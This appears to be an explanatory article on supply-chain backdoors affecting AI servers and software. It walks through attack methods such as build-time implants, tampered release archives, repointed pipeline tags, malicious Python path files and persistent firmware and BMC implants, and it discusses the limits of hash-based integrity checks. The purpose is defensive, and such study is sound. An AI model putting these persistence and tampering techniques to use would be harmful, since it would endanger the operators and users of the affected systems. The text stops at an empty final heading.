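# Backdoors in the AI software supply chain and the use of binary integrity measurement against them

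## The AI software stack, provisioning, and what an integrity check compares

A backdoor is a hidden function that someone deliberately places in a computer system to gain access to it or change its behaviour when they choose. In the AI software supply chain, a backdoor is already in one of the files an AI system runs on when the operator starts using the system. These files include firmware inside the server's chips, the operating system, drivers for the graphics processors (GPUs), thousands of code libraries, and the AI model itself, and they come from many companies and volunteer projects. Many of them arrive as binaries, which are files a machine loads and runs or uses directly, unlike source code, which people can read. Binary integrity measurement is a family of defences that compute a short fingerprint of each such file and compare it with the fingerprint the file should have.

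*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes attacks, in which someone alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are often unintended flaws. A backdoor is an attack in this sense. In 2020 intruders hid one in the updates of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and used it to reach thousands of companies and the US government. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a case in AI software from early 2026, when attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call AI models. The release stole cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that ran it.

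### One AI server from the bottom up

A GPU server contains many small computers besides the main one. Each runs firmware, which is software stored in the device's own chips and present before anyone installs an operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* covers a server with eight GPUs and lists about two dozen components with their version numbers. Besides NVIDIA's own parts, the server has parts from eight other companies: power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, a switch chip from Broadcom, signal repeaters from Astera Labs, network cards from Intel, and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. The operator downloads the release from NVIDIA's support portal as a single compressed archive of four packages, so NVIDIA distributes other makers' firmware along with its own.

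The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that manages the server even when the main system is off. Administrators use it to remotely read the hardware inventory, turn the server on or off, and install firmware, which also makes it very useful to an intruder.

When the server powers up, the main processor runs the system firmware (the BIOS or its modern form, UEFI). The firmware starts a bootloader, a small program that loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then loads the GPU driver, which lets ordinary programs use the GPUs. In Cisco's getting-started guide for its UCS C880A M8 server, the middle of the stack includes Cisco's own BMC firmware, Ubuntu Server 24.04.4 with a 6.8.0 kernel, NVIDIA's driver 580.173.02, and NVIDIA's CUDA and NCCL libraries for computing on GPUs and passing data between them.

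The container sits above the driver and bundles an application with the libraries it needs. It holds Python packages and an inference engine such as vLLM, the program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. The model file comes last and consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produced.

| Layer | Usual supplier | Form in which it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware of boards, GPUs, drives and power supplies | Server maker and its component makers | Already in the chips at delivery, later as update packages |
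| BMC firmware | Server maker | Already in the chips at delivery, later as update packages |
| Bootloader and kernel | A Linux distributor, such as Canonical for Ubuntu | Inside a system image, later as signed packages |
| GPU driver and libraries | GPU maker | Compiled packages, or already in the system image |
| Container | GPU maker, software projects, the operator's own staff | A layered image from a container registry |
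| Python packages | Thousands of companies and volunteers | Archives from a public index, often with compiled parts |
| Inference engine | An open-source project or a vendor | A Python package or a container image |
| Model file | An AI laboratory, or someone who modified its model | Files of weights from a registry such as Hugging Face |

Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much code the software part of such a stack contains. They chose 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering data collection, training, inference and their shared infrastructure. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing those dependencies recursively gives 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. The packages they pull in, which an operator does not deliberately choose, add another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million.

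No single server runs all 48 projects, since a machine that only answers requests has no use for training software. But the count also leaves out the GPU drivers that programs rely on while running and closed firmware of the kind in NVIDIA's list. For components in C and C++, the languages of much low-level software, Cesarano and Monperrus counted only direct dependencies. No operator could read anything close to 392 million lines, so operators fall back on comparing fingerprints.

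### Provisioning, and how a backdoor survives it

Provisioning turns delivered hardware and software into a working machine by setting firmware, installing the system image, fetching packages and containers, loading models and enrolling keys. NVIDIA's *NICo*, an open-source suite of programs for running fleets of AI servers, automates the early part. NVIDIA's *Ingesting Hosts* and *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* describe its sequence, which is roughly as follows.

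1. The operator lists every expected server, with its serial number, the hardware address of its BMC and the BMC's factory password. NICo takes in only the servers on the list.
2. The BMC of a newly cabled server asks for a network address. NICo logs in with the factory password, reads the hardware inventory and changes the password.
3. NICo upgrades host firmware that falls below a minimum version.
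4. NICo installs an operating system on the server's data processing unit, a network card with a processor of its own.
5. NICo configures the BIOS and the boot order, and locks the firmware settings against later changes.
6. NICo compares the hardware with the expected parts list, runs tests if the operator has enabled them, and adds the server to the pool.
7. When a customer takes the server, NICo boots it over the network and installs the system image the customer chose.
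8. The operator or the customer does the rest: packages, containers, inference engine, model. NICo does not manage installed software once the host has started to boot.

NICo can also require remote attestation, in which a machine sends a signed report of its measurements to a remote verifier. NVIDIA disables this feature by default.

Provisioning often fails to remove a backdoor, which can persist in three ways.

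If the system image, the driver or a Python package contains a backdoor, wiping the disk and reinstalling puts it back. Containers make such a backdoor hard to see. The recipe for a container image may combine several other suppliers' images with packages from several sources, and as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, no single manifest declares everything that ends up inside. When NVIDIA changes one of its widely used base images, the change also reaches the training jobs and inference services built on it.

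The backdoor may be somewhere that provisioning does not overwrite, such as firmware. OpenStack's Bare Metal service is an open-source tool for handing physical servers from one user to the next. According to OpenStack's *Security Overview*, by default the service erases local disks between users but does not reset the BIOS or rewrite the firmware of the machine or its peripherals. NICo goes further by maintaining a baseline for system and BMC firmware and checking firmware integrity again between customers. But during intake it upgrades host firmware only if the version is too old, so firmware that reports a recent enough version number stays as delivered. The BMC, which may itself contain the backdoor, supplies the inventory.

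The backdoor may also be in the provisioning tool. NICo holds the BMC and firmware passwords for the whole site, controls what each server boots, and performs the attestation checks when the operator has enabled them. An altered copy could plant a backdoor in every machine it provisions and then report no problems. Cesarano and Monperrus raise the same concern about the automated systems that build and deploy AI software, which hold credentials for package registries, model registries and production clusters.

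### What the check compares

A file's fingerprint is its digest, or hash, which a fixed public function computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the file is a one-page script or a model of several hundred gigabytes. Changing one bit of the file yields an unrelated digest, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. In this field, measuring a component means computing and recording its digest, usually just before it runs.

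A file's maker creates a digital signature by signing the file's digest with a private key that only the maker should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key signed that digest.

A reference value is the digest that a verifier expects for a good component. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineering community's standard vocabulary for attestation, record "known-good values" and "golden measurements" as other names for it. Write *H* for the hash function, *b* for the binary in hand and *R* for the set of reference values. The integrity check is then

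> accept *b* if *H*(*b*) ∈ *R*, and otherwise reject it.

*R* is a set because several versions of a component can be acceptable at the same time. NVIDIA's measured boot documentation groups golden values by system vendor, BIOS version and product name, and allows several entries for each combination. A signature check fits the same formula, with *R* containing every digest that the key's holder has signed or ever will sign. The operator then doesn't need a list, but the key's holder decides what *R* contains.

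*R* comes from a provider of reference values, typically a manufacturer, according to Birkholz and colleagues. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* describes the usual arrangement, in which the company publishes the values for each software and firmware release and the verifier compares them with a report from the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM is a chip or firmware function that accumulates measurements and signs reports of them. An example on a wiki of the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, shows how to fetch a file of reference values for the firmware of a ConnectX-7 network card. The file comes from an NVIDIA server and lists NVIDIA as its signer.

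An operator can also record values from its own machines and compare later boots with them. NICo uses measured boot this way to confirm that the small system image it runs during intake does not change between boots. This comparison can reveal changes made after the values were recorded, but if a component already had a backdoor at that point, the backdoored version becomes the standard for later checks.

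If the check succeeds, *b* is the same file as the *b*₀ that produced the matching entry in *R*, since two different files do not in practice share a digest. The operator then knows that the bytes are the expected ones, but not whether they are harmless. A backdoor that was already in *b*₀ when the reference value was computed passes the check every time, on every machine. The check also rejects a harmless update if *R* does not yet include its digest. A match is even weaker evidence that a trained model is harmless, because the digest carries no information about how the model was trained.

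So the assurance a successful check gives depends on who could have altered the file before the reference value existed, and who could have altered *R*.

### Four adversaries

The weakest adversary here tampers in transit, altering a file after the maker has finished it and before the operator installs it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, lists real incidents by point of attack. In one, an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that customers of Codecov downloaded directly. In another, a researcher ran mirrors of several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them. The check works well against this adversary if *R* reaches the operator by a different route from the file. A digest posted on the same server as the file is of little use, because whoever replaces the file can also replace the digest. NIST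 (2022), the US standards agency, demonstrated a similar comparison for laptops and servers on their way to buyers. It relies on vendors storing identifying information inside each device.

An intruder in the build system acts earlier, on the machines that turn source code into binaries. This happened at SolarWinds, where the implant added malicious code during each build. The maker, unaware of the change, then computes the digest of the altered file and signs it, so *H*(*b*) ∈ *R* holds and the signature is genuine. A reviewer who reads all the source code finds nothing, because the source is clean. The only sign of the intrusion may be that the binary no longer corresponds to its source.

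An insider with legitimate access can avoid even that discrepancy by putting the backdoor in the source itself. A contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap did this with a change that redirected funds to the contractor. A faithful build of that source contains the backdoor, and all the records about the build are true. The remedy is to require a second person to approve each change, but SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, lists as unaddressed both collusion between two trusted people and harmful changes that look benign to their reviewer.

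The most powerful adversary is a supplier who wants to insert a backdoor or is compelled to. Such a supplier controls the source, the build, the signing key and the reference values, and so chooses both *b* and *R* in the formula. The check can then confirm only that the operator received what the supplier meant to send. SLSA excludes "organizations that intentionally produce malicious software" from its scope. It may at least force malicious code in open-source software into public view, but it does not address malicious producers of closed-source software. The working draft leaves customers to find another basis for trust, such as an active user community or the supplier's legal and reputational incentives, and calls the decision "a judgement call with no straightforward answer."

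Suppliers hold this position in ordinary business, without ill intent. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company both vouches for its networking products and provides their golden measurements. This is to be expected, since the maker knows best which bytes it shipped. But an operator who checks a network card against those measurements relies on NVIDIA both to vouch for the card and to supply the values it is checked against.

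## How a binary is altered before release

In most documented backdoor cases, an outsider gained access to one stage of the supplier's work and changed the file there.

Developers keep source code in a repository, often on GitHub, a hosting service that stores each change as a commit. An automated pipeline fetches a chosen commit, runs tests and security scans, compiles the code, packs the result into a release file, signs it and uploads it to a registry such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). Users download the file from the registry. An attacker can alter the software at any of these points. Anything produced before the change usually stays clean, so a defender who knows where the change happened knows which copy to compare the file with.

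### During compilation: SolarWinds, 2020

The intruders who altered SolarWinds' updates entered the company's network in September 2019. That autumn they inserted harmless test code into a release of Orion, the company's network management product, apparently to see whether anyone would notice. In February 2020 they installed the real implant on the build machines.

The security company CrowdStrike named the implant SUNSPOT and found that it monitored the build machine for the program that compiles Orion. When a build started, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the compiler to finish and then restored the original. It also ran checks to keep the build from failing, since an error message would have prompted a developer to investigate.

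In the SolarWinds attack, the altered source existed only on the build machine, and only while a build was running. SolarWinds signed the resulting library with its genuine certificate and offered it to customers from March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The intruders went on to break into far fewer. In February 2021, the White House put the number at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

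Building the same source on a machine the intruders did not control would have produced a different library. Customers could not run this check because Orion is closed source. SolarWinds could have, and it later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. The comparison works only if untampered builds produce identical files and the compiler has not been altered, since an altered compiler would put the same backdoor into every build.

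### In the release archive: XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is an open-source compression package that nearly every Linux system includes. Linux distributors compile it themselves, so an implant on the maintainers' build machine would have achieved little. But many compile it from a release archive that a maintainer packs and uploads by hand, and that archive can contain files that aren't in the public repository.

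A maintainer using the name Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years earning that position, split the backdoor into two parts. The larger part was disguised compiled code, which Jia Tan committed to the public repository among the project's compressed test files, where a reviewer sees only unreadable data. The smaller part was an altered build script that activated the larger one. Jia Tan put the script only into the release archives of version 5.6.0, on 24 February 2024, and version 5.6.1, on 9 March.

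When a distributor built a Debian- or Red Hat-style package for 64-bit Intel or AMD processors, the script unpacked the hidden code and linked it into the compression library. On several distributions, the remote login server loads that library indirectly. The backdoor let the holder of a particular private key run commands on such a machine without logging in.

The altered versions reached users of test editions of Linux: Debian's testing and unstable branches, pre-release Fedora, openSUSE Tumbleweed and Kali Linux. They did not reach the stable editions that most servers run, but Ubuntu 24.04, the system on the Cisco AI server described earlier, was only a few weeks from release. Canonical discarded the packages it had compiled for that release since late February, rebuilt them on fresh machines and delayed the test version by a week.

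Anyone who built from the repository, or from the archives that GitHub generates from it automatically, got an ordinary library. Those copies also contained the hidden code, but nothing activated it. Comparing the maintainer's archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script, but in practice that comparison is noisy because even honest releases routinely include generated build scripts that are not in the repository.

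Rebuilding from source, the remedy for SolarWinds, fails here because a second build from the same archive reproduces the backdoored library. A rebuild can expose the backdoor only if it starts from a clean copy of the source. The archive's signature was also genuine, since Jia Tan was authorized to sign it.

### Through a tool the pipeline runs: Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

Companies use LiteLLM as a library and also run it as a central gateway that stores their access keys for many AI providers, so a backdoor in it can expose every key at once. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 started in a different product, Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities.

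Many projects run Trivy in their pipelines as a ready-made step that GitHub fetches from Trivy's repository at each run. A pipeline usually refers to the step by a tag, a readable label, such as a version number, that points to one commit. Anyone with sufficient rights over the repository can move the tag to another commit.

On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP repointed version tags of Trivy's pipeline steps to commits containing a credential stealer. Trend Micro reports that the group used credentials that were still valid and changed 76 of the 77 tags of the main step and all seven tags of a companion step. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts 75 of 76 tags for the main step, and adds that the group also published a poisoned version of Trivy itself through GitHub and container registries. The stealer searched the memory of the pipeline's worker process for secrets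 and collected cloud and login keys from disk. The scan then ran and printed its normal output, so a developer reading the log had no reason to suspect anything.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces how the attack on Trivy led to the compromise of LiteLLM. On 24 March, five days after the attack on Trivy, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they uploaded the files directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline.

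HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that both versions had malicious code in the gateway's main server file, which ran when a program loaded the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python executes whenever it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM. The file had a bug. Its code launched a new Python process, which ran the file again, and this repeated until one user's machine ran out of memory and the user looked for the cause.

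The two versions went live at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later. People who installed LiteLLM in that time without specifying a version received the malicious code, as did people whose other software installed LiteLLM as a dependency. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* notes that research groups' estimates of the attack's reach vary considerably.

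LiteLLM's source on GitHub and its official container image stayed clean. The image did not pick up the new releases because its build recipe specifies exact dependency versions.

PyPI publishes a digest for every file, and the standard installer checks each download against it. The attackers' package passed this check because PyPI had computed the digest from the file they uploaded. Comparing the package with the Git repository would have revealed the added code. LiteLLM later checked its older releases this way. It downloaded each file, computed its SHA-256 digest, scanned it for traces of the attack and compared its contents with the matching commit. Its published tables list 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images, all of which matched.

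### Through control of the release process: LiteLLM, October 2026

Seven months later, on 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release, version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's root cause analysis, starts with a mistake in May.

On 27 May someone committed a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental service that let AI agents in the cloud propose changes to code on GitHub. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but they failed to revoke the master key. Overwriting a commit removes it from the normal history but does not delete copies that other people have made, so anyone who had seen the key could still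 use it.

An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The Agent Platform held a GitHub access token to submit the agents' proposals. The token belonged to the account of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits on its scope, so it gave the attacker the owner's powers over every repository. Submitting proposals calls for a dedicated service account with narrow rights. GitHub also did not ask for a second factor before sensitive actions, because it issues such tokens after the user has already passed that check.

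The attacker next collected more identities. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates this to 22:11 UTC the same evening. The attacker added commits to throwaway branches, which ran pipeline jobs that sent out whatever secrets the pipeline could read, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of the runs. Zanki's *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the security company Socket also found these jobs. LiteLLM did not suspect its GitHub accounts until the malicious release was out.

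LiteLLM built its releases from a separate releaser repository, which specified where the pipeline fetched the source. The attacker first submitted a legitimate-looking proposal to change that location but could not get the necessary approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the repository's restrictions and pushed the change directly. After that, the pipeline fetched its source from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real BerriAI/litellm with a hyphen added to the name.

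A release still needed two people. Normally, an authorised engineer starts it and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to get bug fixes out faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

Jensen and Wang and The Hacker News give the times for the rest of the day.

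| 21 October, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and points the pipeline at the lookalike repository |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes container images on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
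| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the malicious container images |

The container images took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to that registry.

The release came to PyPI as seven installable packages for Linux, macOS and Windows. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that each contained the same three added files. The files collected login keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the model providers' keys stored in a gateway's database. They also started a background program that fetched and ran further code every hour, so the attacker could continue to act on an infected machine after the initial theft.

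The package was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to figures from the cloud security company Wiz cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models those accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victims' expense. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

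The public repository, the previous release (1.106.2) and both release candidates of 1.107.0 were clean. LiteLLM reports that customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

Comparing the release with the public repository would have exposed it, and Singh did so on the day of the attack. The release's version tag pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC whose configuration gave the version as 1.108.0. The source archive on PyPI mostly matched a different commit, from 08:50, with five files edited. Four of the edits were harmless and also appear in earlier legitimate releases. The fifth added one line to a build configuration file, which made the build tool copy the attacker's folder into the finished packages. The source archive did not contain that folder, so someone who read only the archive would have had only that line to notice. The tampering was easier to detect in the finished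 packages, because each held three files that no public commit contains.

A rule that automatically rejects any release that differs from the repository would have stopped 1.107.0, but it would also have stopped legitimate LiteLLM releases because of the four harmless edits. XZ's archives had the same problem. A project that wants outsiders to run this comparison has to remove such differences, or at least document them.

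### Why the hardening after March did not prevent it

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant security team and paused releases. It resumed on 30 March with a new pipeline, which it described as having isolated environments, stronger security gates and safer release separation. A post on PyTorch's Korean forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), notes that the releaser repository dates from this redesign. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* listed short-lived credentials and release auditing among the goals. The company also began signing its container images.

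These measures were a good response to the March attack, in which the attackers used a stolen publishing credential to bypass the pipeline. LiteLLM made the pipeline harder to bypass and gave users a way to recognise its output. It also planned to add build provenance, a signed record of how the pipeline made each file, which it said would let users "independently verify that a release came from us". But the malicious file in October did come from LiteLLM, because the attacker went through the pipeline, which ran normally on the wrong source.

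The protections on the releaser repository stopped the attacker's first attempt, which used the engineers' identities. But they were settings inside a GitHub organisation, which the organisation's owner can change. According to the root cause analysis of 23 October, one token was enough to switch them off. This gives little support to the word "independent" in the company's first incident post, on 21 October, which said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". LiteLLM has itself warned that parts of that post were inaccurate or incomplete.

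LiteLLM had also not hardened the part of the company where that token was stored. The token was in an experimental tool that wasn't used to publish releases, and the tool's key leaked two months after the March clean-up.

On Jensen and Wang's account, relaxing the approval rule made the attack harder to notice but was not necessary for it. Under the old rule, the attacker would have needed the device in the office unless they removed the requirement, which Jensen and Wang concede the owner's token allowed. They believe the attacker used the two engineers' tokens instead to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log.

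After the October attack, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it could trust, and began revoking every token for every internal system and vendor. It replaced its image signing key on 23 October. In November it moved to keyless signing, in which the pipeline obtains a short-lived key for each release, so there is no long-term key to steal. Keyless signing would not have stopped version 1.107.0, because the pipeline signed whatever it built and the attacker did not need to steal a key. A control that could have stopped the release would have to be one that the organisation's owner cannot change from GitHub, such as having the people who install the package compare it with the public source.

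### At the distribution channel: the Claude Code extension, autumn 2026

A finished file may pass through another company's registry or marketplace, where someone can alter it without access to the maker's source code, build system or signing key. In autumn 2026, the marketplace for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, carried an altered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

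An editor extension generally runs with the permissions of the developer who installs it, so it can read the developer's source code and any keys stored on the machine. An attacker can use that access to reach the developer's own releases, much as the attackers in March moved from Trivy to LiteLLM.

If an attacker alters an extension only at a marketplace, the change affects people who install it from there but leaves the publisher's own copy intact. This is tampering in transit, and the altered file would not match a digest obtained directly from the publisher. But editors usually install and update extensions without involving the user, so the comparison has to be automatic to be useful.

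A channel can also deliver a malicious file under a name that people already trust. Besides the image labelled v1.107.0, the October attack changed the images behind LiteLLM's labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". An operator who requested "latest" at noon on 21 October received the malicious image without choosing to upgrade. Requesting an image by its digest would have returned the same image as the day before, or nothing. Similarly, a pipeline that named a full commit fingerprint instead of a Trivy tag would have continued to fetch the old code for that step. However, an operator who pins versions this way also stops receiving security fixes until someone reviews and changes the pin.

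Removing a file from the channel may not end its distribution. In March, LiteLLM said its malicious packages were live for about 40 minutes, but it advised everyone who had installed LiteLLM up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload, to check their systems. eSecurity Planet cites a Google investigation that found an installation window of more than six hours. Caches and mirrors that still held the packages could explain the difference.

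### Clean copies and useful comparisons

The table lists the comparison that would have exposed each change. The Trivy attack has its own row because it compromised other projects' pipelines.

| Case | What the attacker changed | What stayed clean | Who received it | Comparison that shows a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | One source file on the build machine, during compilation | The source repository | About 18,000 customers | The shipped library against a second build of the same source on a separate machine |
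| XZ Utils, 2024 | A build script in the release archive, which activated code hidden in test files | Builds made directly from the repository | Users of test editions of several Linux distributions | The release archive against the repository |
| Trivy, March 2026 | The commits behind nearly all version tags, and one Trivy release | Earlier commits, for pipelines that named them exactly | Projects that ran Trivy in their pipelines, including LiteLLM | The commit a tag points to now against the commit it pointed to before |
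| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | Packages uploaded straight to PyPI | The GitHub source and the official container image | People and builds that installed without a fixed version | The package against the repository |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | The repository from which the pipeline fetched its source | The public repository, version 1.106.2 and the enterprise release | About 49,000 downloads from PyPI, plus users of four container labels | The package against the public repository |
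| Claude Code extension, autumn 2026 | The copy on Cursor's marketplace | The publisher's own copy, if the change was only at the marketplace | People who installed it from that marketplace | The marketplace file's digest against the publisher's |

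## Backdoors in firmware and other places that reinstallation does not overwrite

An implant is malicious code added to a device or system. Whether it survives a reinstallation depends on where it is stored and what the provisioning tool overwrites.

| Where the implant sits | What provisioning usually rewrites | What it leaves alone | What removes the implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python startup files | The system disk or container | Python environments on shared storage | Deleting the environment and rebuilding it from clean packages |
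| Base images and caches | Nothing, because it copies from them | Saved images, stored build steps, package mirrors | Deleting every affected copy and rebuilding without the cache |
| Bootloader | The copy on the system disk | Boot settings and added keys on the motherboard | Erasing the whole disk and resetting the settings and keys |
| UEFI firmware | Settings, and the code if its version is too old | Code that reports a recent version | Writing clean firmware by a route the implant does not control |
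| BMC firmware | Passwords and accounts, and the code if its version is too old | Code that reports a recent version | Writing clean firmware by a route the implant does not control |
| GPUs, network cards, drives | Data on the drives, sometimes a network card's operating system | Most device firmware | Rewriting the firmware or replacing the device |

### Startup files, base images and caches

When Python starts, it reads any path files in its package folder. These text files mainly list other folders to search for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". Path files have legitimate uses, such as letting developers work on a package without reinstalling it after every edit, so the presence of one is not in itself suspicious.

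Both 2026 attacks on LiteLLM used a malicious path file, which ran in every program that shared the same Python environment (one copy of Python with its installed packages). Python's package installer is also a Python program, so using it to uninstall LiteLLM ran the file again. Uninstalling also left behind anything the file had already started, such as October's background program that fetched new code every hour. Python has an option to skip path files at startup, but it also makes installed packages unavailable, so few AI programs would work with it.

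Reinstalling the disk or replacing the container deletes the malicious file if it is stored there. But on many AI clusters, researchers keep their Python environments on shared network storage, which each server connects to after it boots. Reinstalling a server doesn't overwrite that storage, so if the file is there, a freshly installed server runs it as soon as someone starts Python from the shared environment.

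When a base image or cache contains a backdoor, provisioning itself spreads it. Operators build container images in steps, and the build tool usually stores each step's result for reuse while the instructions stay the same. If one step had installed the newest LiteLLM at noon on 21 October, the tool would have stored a layer containing version 1.107.0 and could have kept copying it into new images long after PyPI withdrew the package. A company's private PyPI mirror can also keep a withdrawn package, and so can a saved system image that the operator installs on every new server.

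A reference value computed from an affected image won't reveal the problem, so the operator has to find and delete the images and caches that received files during the attack, then rebuild with the cache turned off.

### The bootloader and the UEFI firmware

The bootloader normally sits in a small partition of the system disk. Erasing the whole disk removes it, but some installers keep an existing boot partition and only add to it. Servers that boot over the network, as NICo's do when a new customer takes over, get their bootloader for that boot from the provisioning system instead of the disk.

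The motherboard keeps boot settings in a flash chip, so erasing the disk does not affect them. BlackLotus, Windows malware that the security company ESET analysed in 2023, installed its own bootloader on the disk and added its makers' key to a list, stored in that chip, of keys that the boot process accepts. The key survives a reinstallation, so ESET advised victims to remove it as well as reinstalling Windows.

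The UEFI firmware is also stored in flash memory, and it runs before the bootloader. An implant there can alter each later stage as it loads, so a newly installed operating system may be compromised the first time it starts.

Researchers have found such implants in real attacks. ESET described the first, LoJax, in 2018. It attributed LoJax to Sednit, a hacking group also known as Fancy Bear, which was targeting government bodies in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe. After taking control of Windows, the attackers read the firmware out of the flash chip, added a module and wrote the result back. This worked on motherboards with missing or badly configured write protection. The module put malware back on the Windows disk at every start, so neither reinstalling Windows nor replacing the disk removed LoJax. ESET recommended rewriting the flash with clean firmware or, if that was impossible,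 replacing the motherboard.

MoonBounce, which Kaspersky described in January 2022, was harder to spot. Its makers modified an existing part of the firmware instead of adding a module, and the code it launched ran only in memory, so a search of the disk would not find it. Kaspersky found the implant on a single machine and linked it to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group.

Neither case involved an AI server, but AI servers also keep UEFI firmware in flash. In both cases the attackers changed the firmware on a machine already in use, so the flash chip's contents no longer matched the manufacturer's release. Comparing the chip's contents with that release would reveal the change, as long as the program reading the chip does not get its data from the altered firmware. A later section covers how a machine measures its own firmware.

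### BMC firmware and the Cloudborne test

NVIDIA warns that compromised BMCs become "a platform for persistence across every system they control" and that operators may find the compromise difficult or impossible to detect.

The clearest test of whether a BMC implant survives provisioning dates from 2019 and concerned bare-metal clouds, which rent whole physical servers to one customer after another. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) points out that a single server could pass through dozens of customers, each with direct control of the hardware. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it has an interest in the subject. Its researchers tested whether one customer's change to the BMC would reach the next, a problem they called Cloudborne.

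The researchers chose SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal service, where some servers had Supermicro BMC firmware with weaknesses that let a customer replace it. They told The Register (2019) that they picked a data centre that seemed to have only a few servers of one type, which improved their chances of renting the same server twice. Threatpost reports the steps they took.

1. The researchers rented a server and confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware listed on Supermicro's site.
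2. They wrote down the serial numbers of the chassis and the product.
3. They installed BMC firmware with a harmless change in it, and created an extra administrator account on the BMC.
4. They returned the server to IBM.
5. Using a different customer account, they rented servers until one came back with the same serial numbers.

IBM's process reset the BMC's accounts, which removed the extra administrator account, but it did not rewrite the firmware, so the researchers' change was still there. A policy of updating old firmware, like NICo's at intake, would not have helped either, because the BMC already had the latest version before the researchers altered it.

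IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium considered it critical. In late February 2019, IBM announced that before handing a server to another customer it would rewrite the BMC's firmware, even if the BMC reported an up-to-date version, erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords. This was the right remedy for what the test had found. But on the morning of 26 February, according to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said that it still had unauthorised access to a server in IBM's cloud. IBM's new procedure may not have reached that machine yet.

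Cloudborne tested one provider and one kind of server, and the change it made was harmless. An attacker also could not choose the server's next renter. Still, the attack would have cost little more than the rent, and a working implant would have used the same storage as the harmless change. John Loucaides of Eclypsium told Data Center Knowledge that the problem could arise at any cloud provider.

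In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, a BMC implant that attackers had used to wipe servers' disks. It infected iLO, the BMC in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's servers, on Gen8 and Gen9 models. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update and reported that the update had succeeded. Remedies that rewrite the firmware, including IBM's, are therefore unreliable if they do so through the BMC being cleaned. A technician can write to the flash chip directly with external equipment, but doing this for thousands of servers between customers is impractical. Many servers also keep a backup copy of their firmware, which the technician would have to replace too.

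### What operators do now

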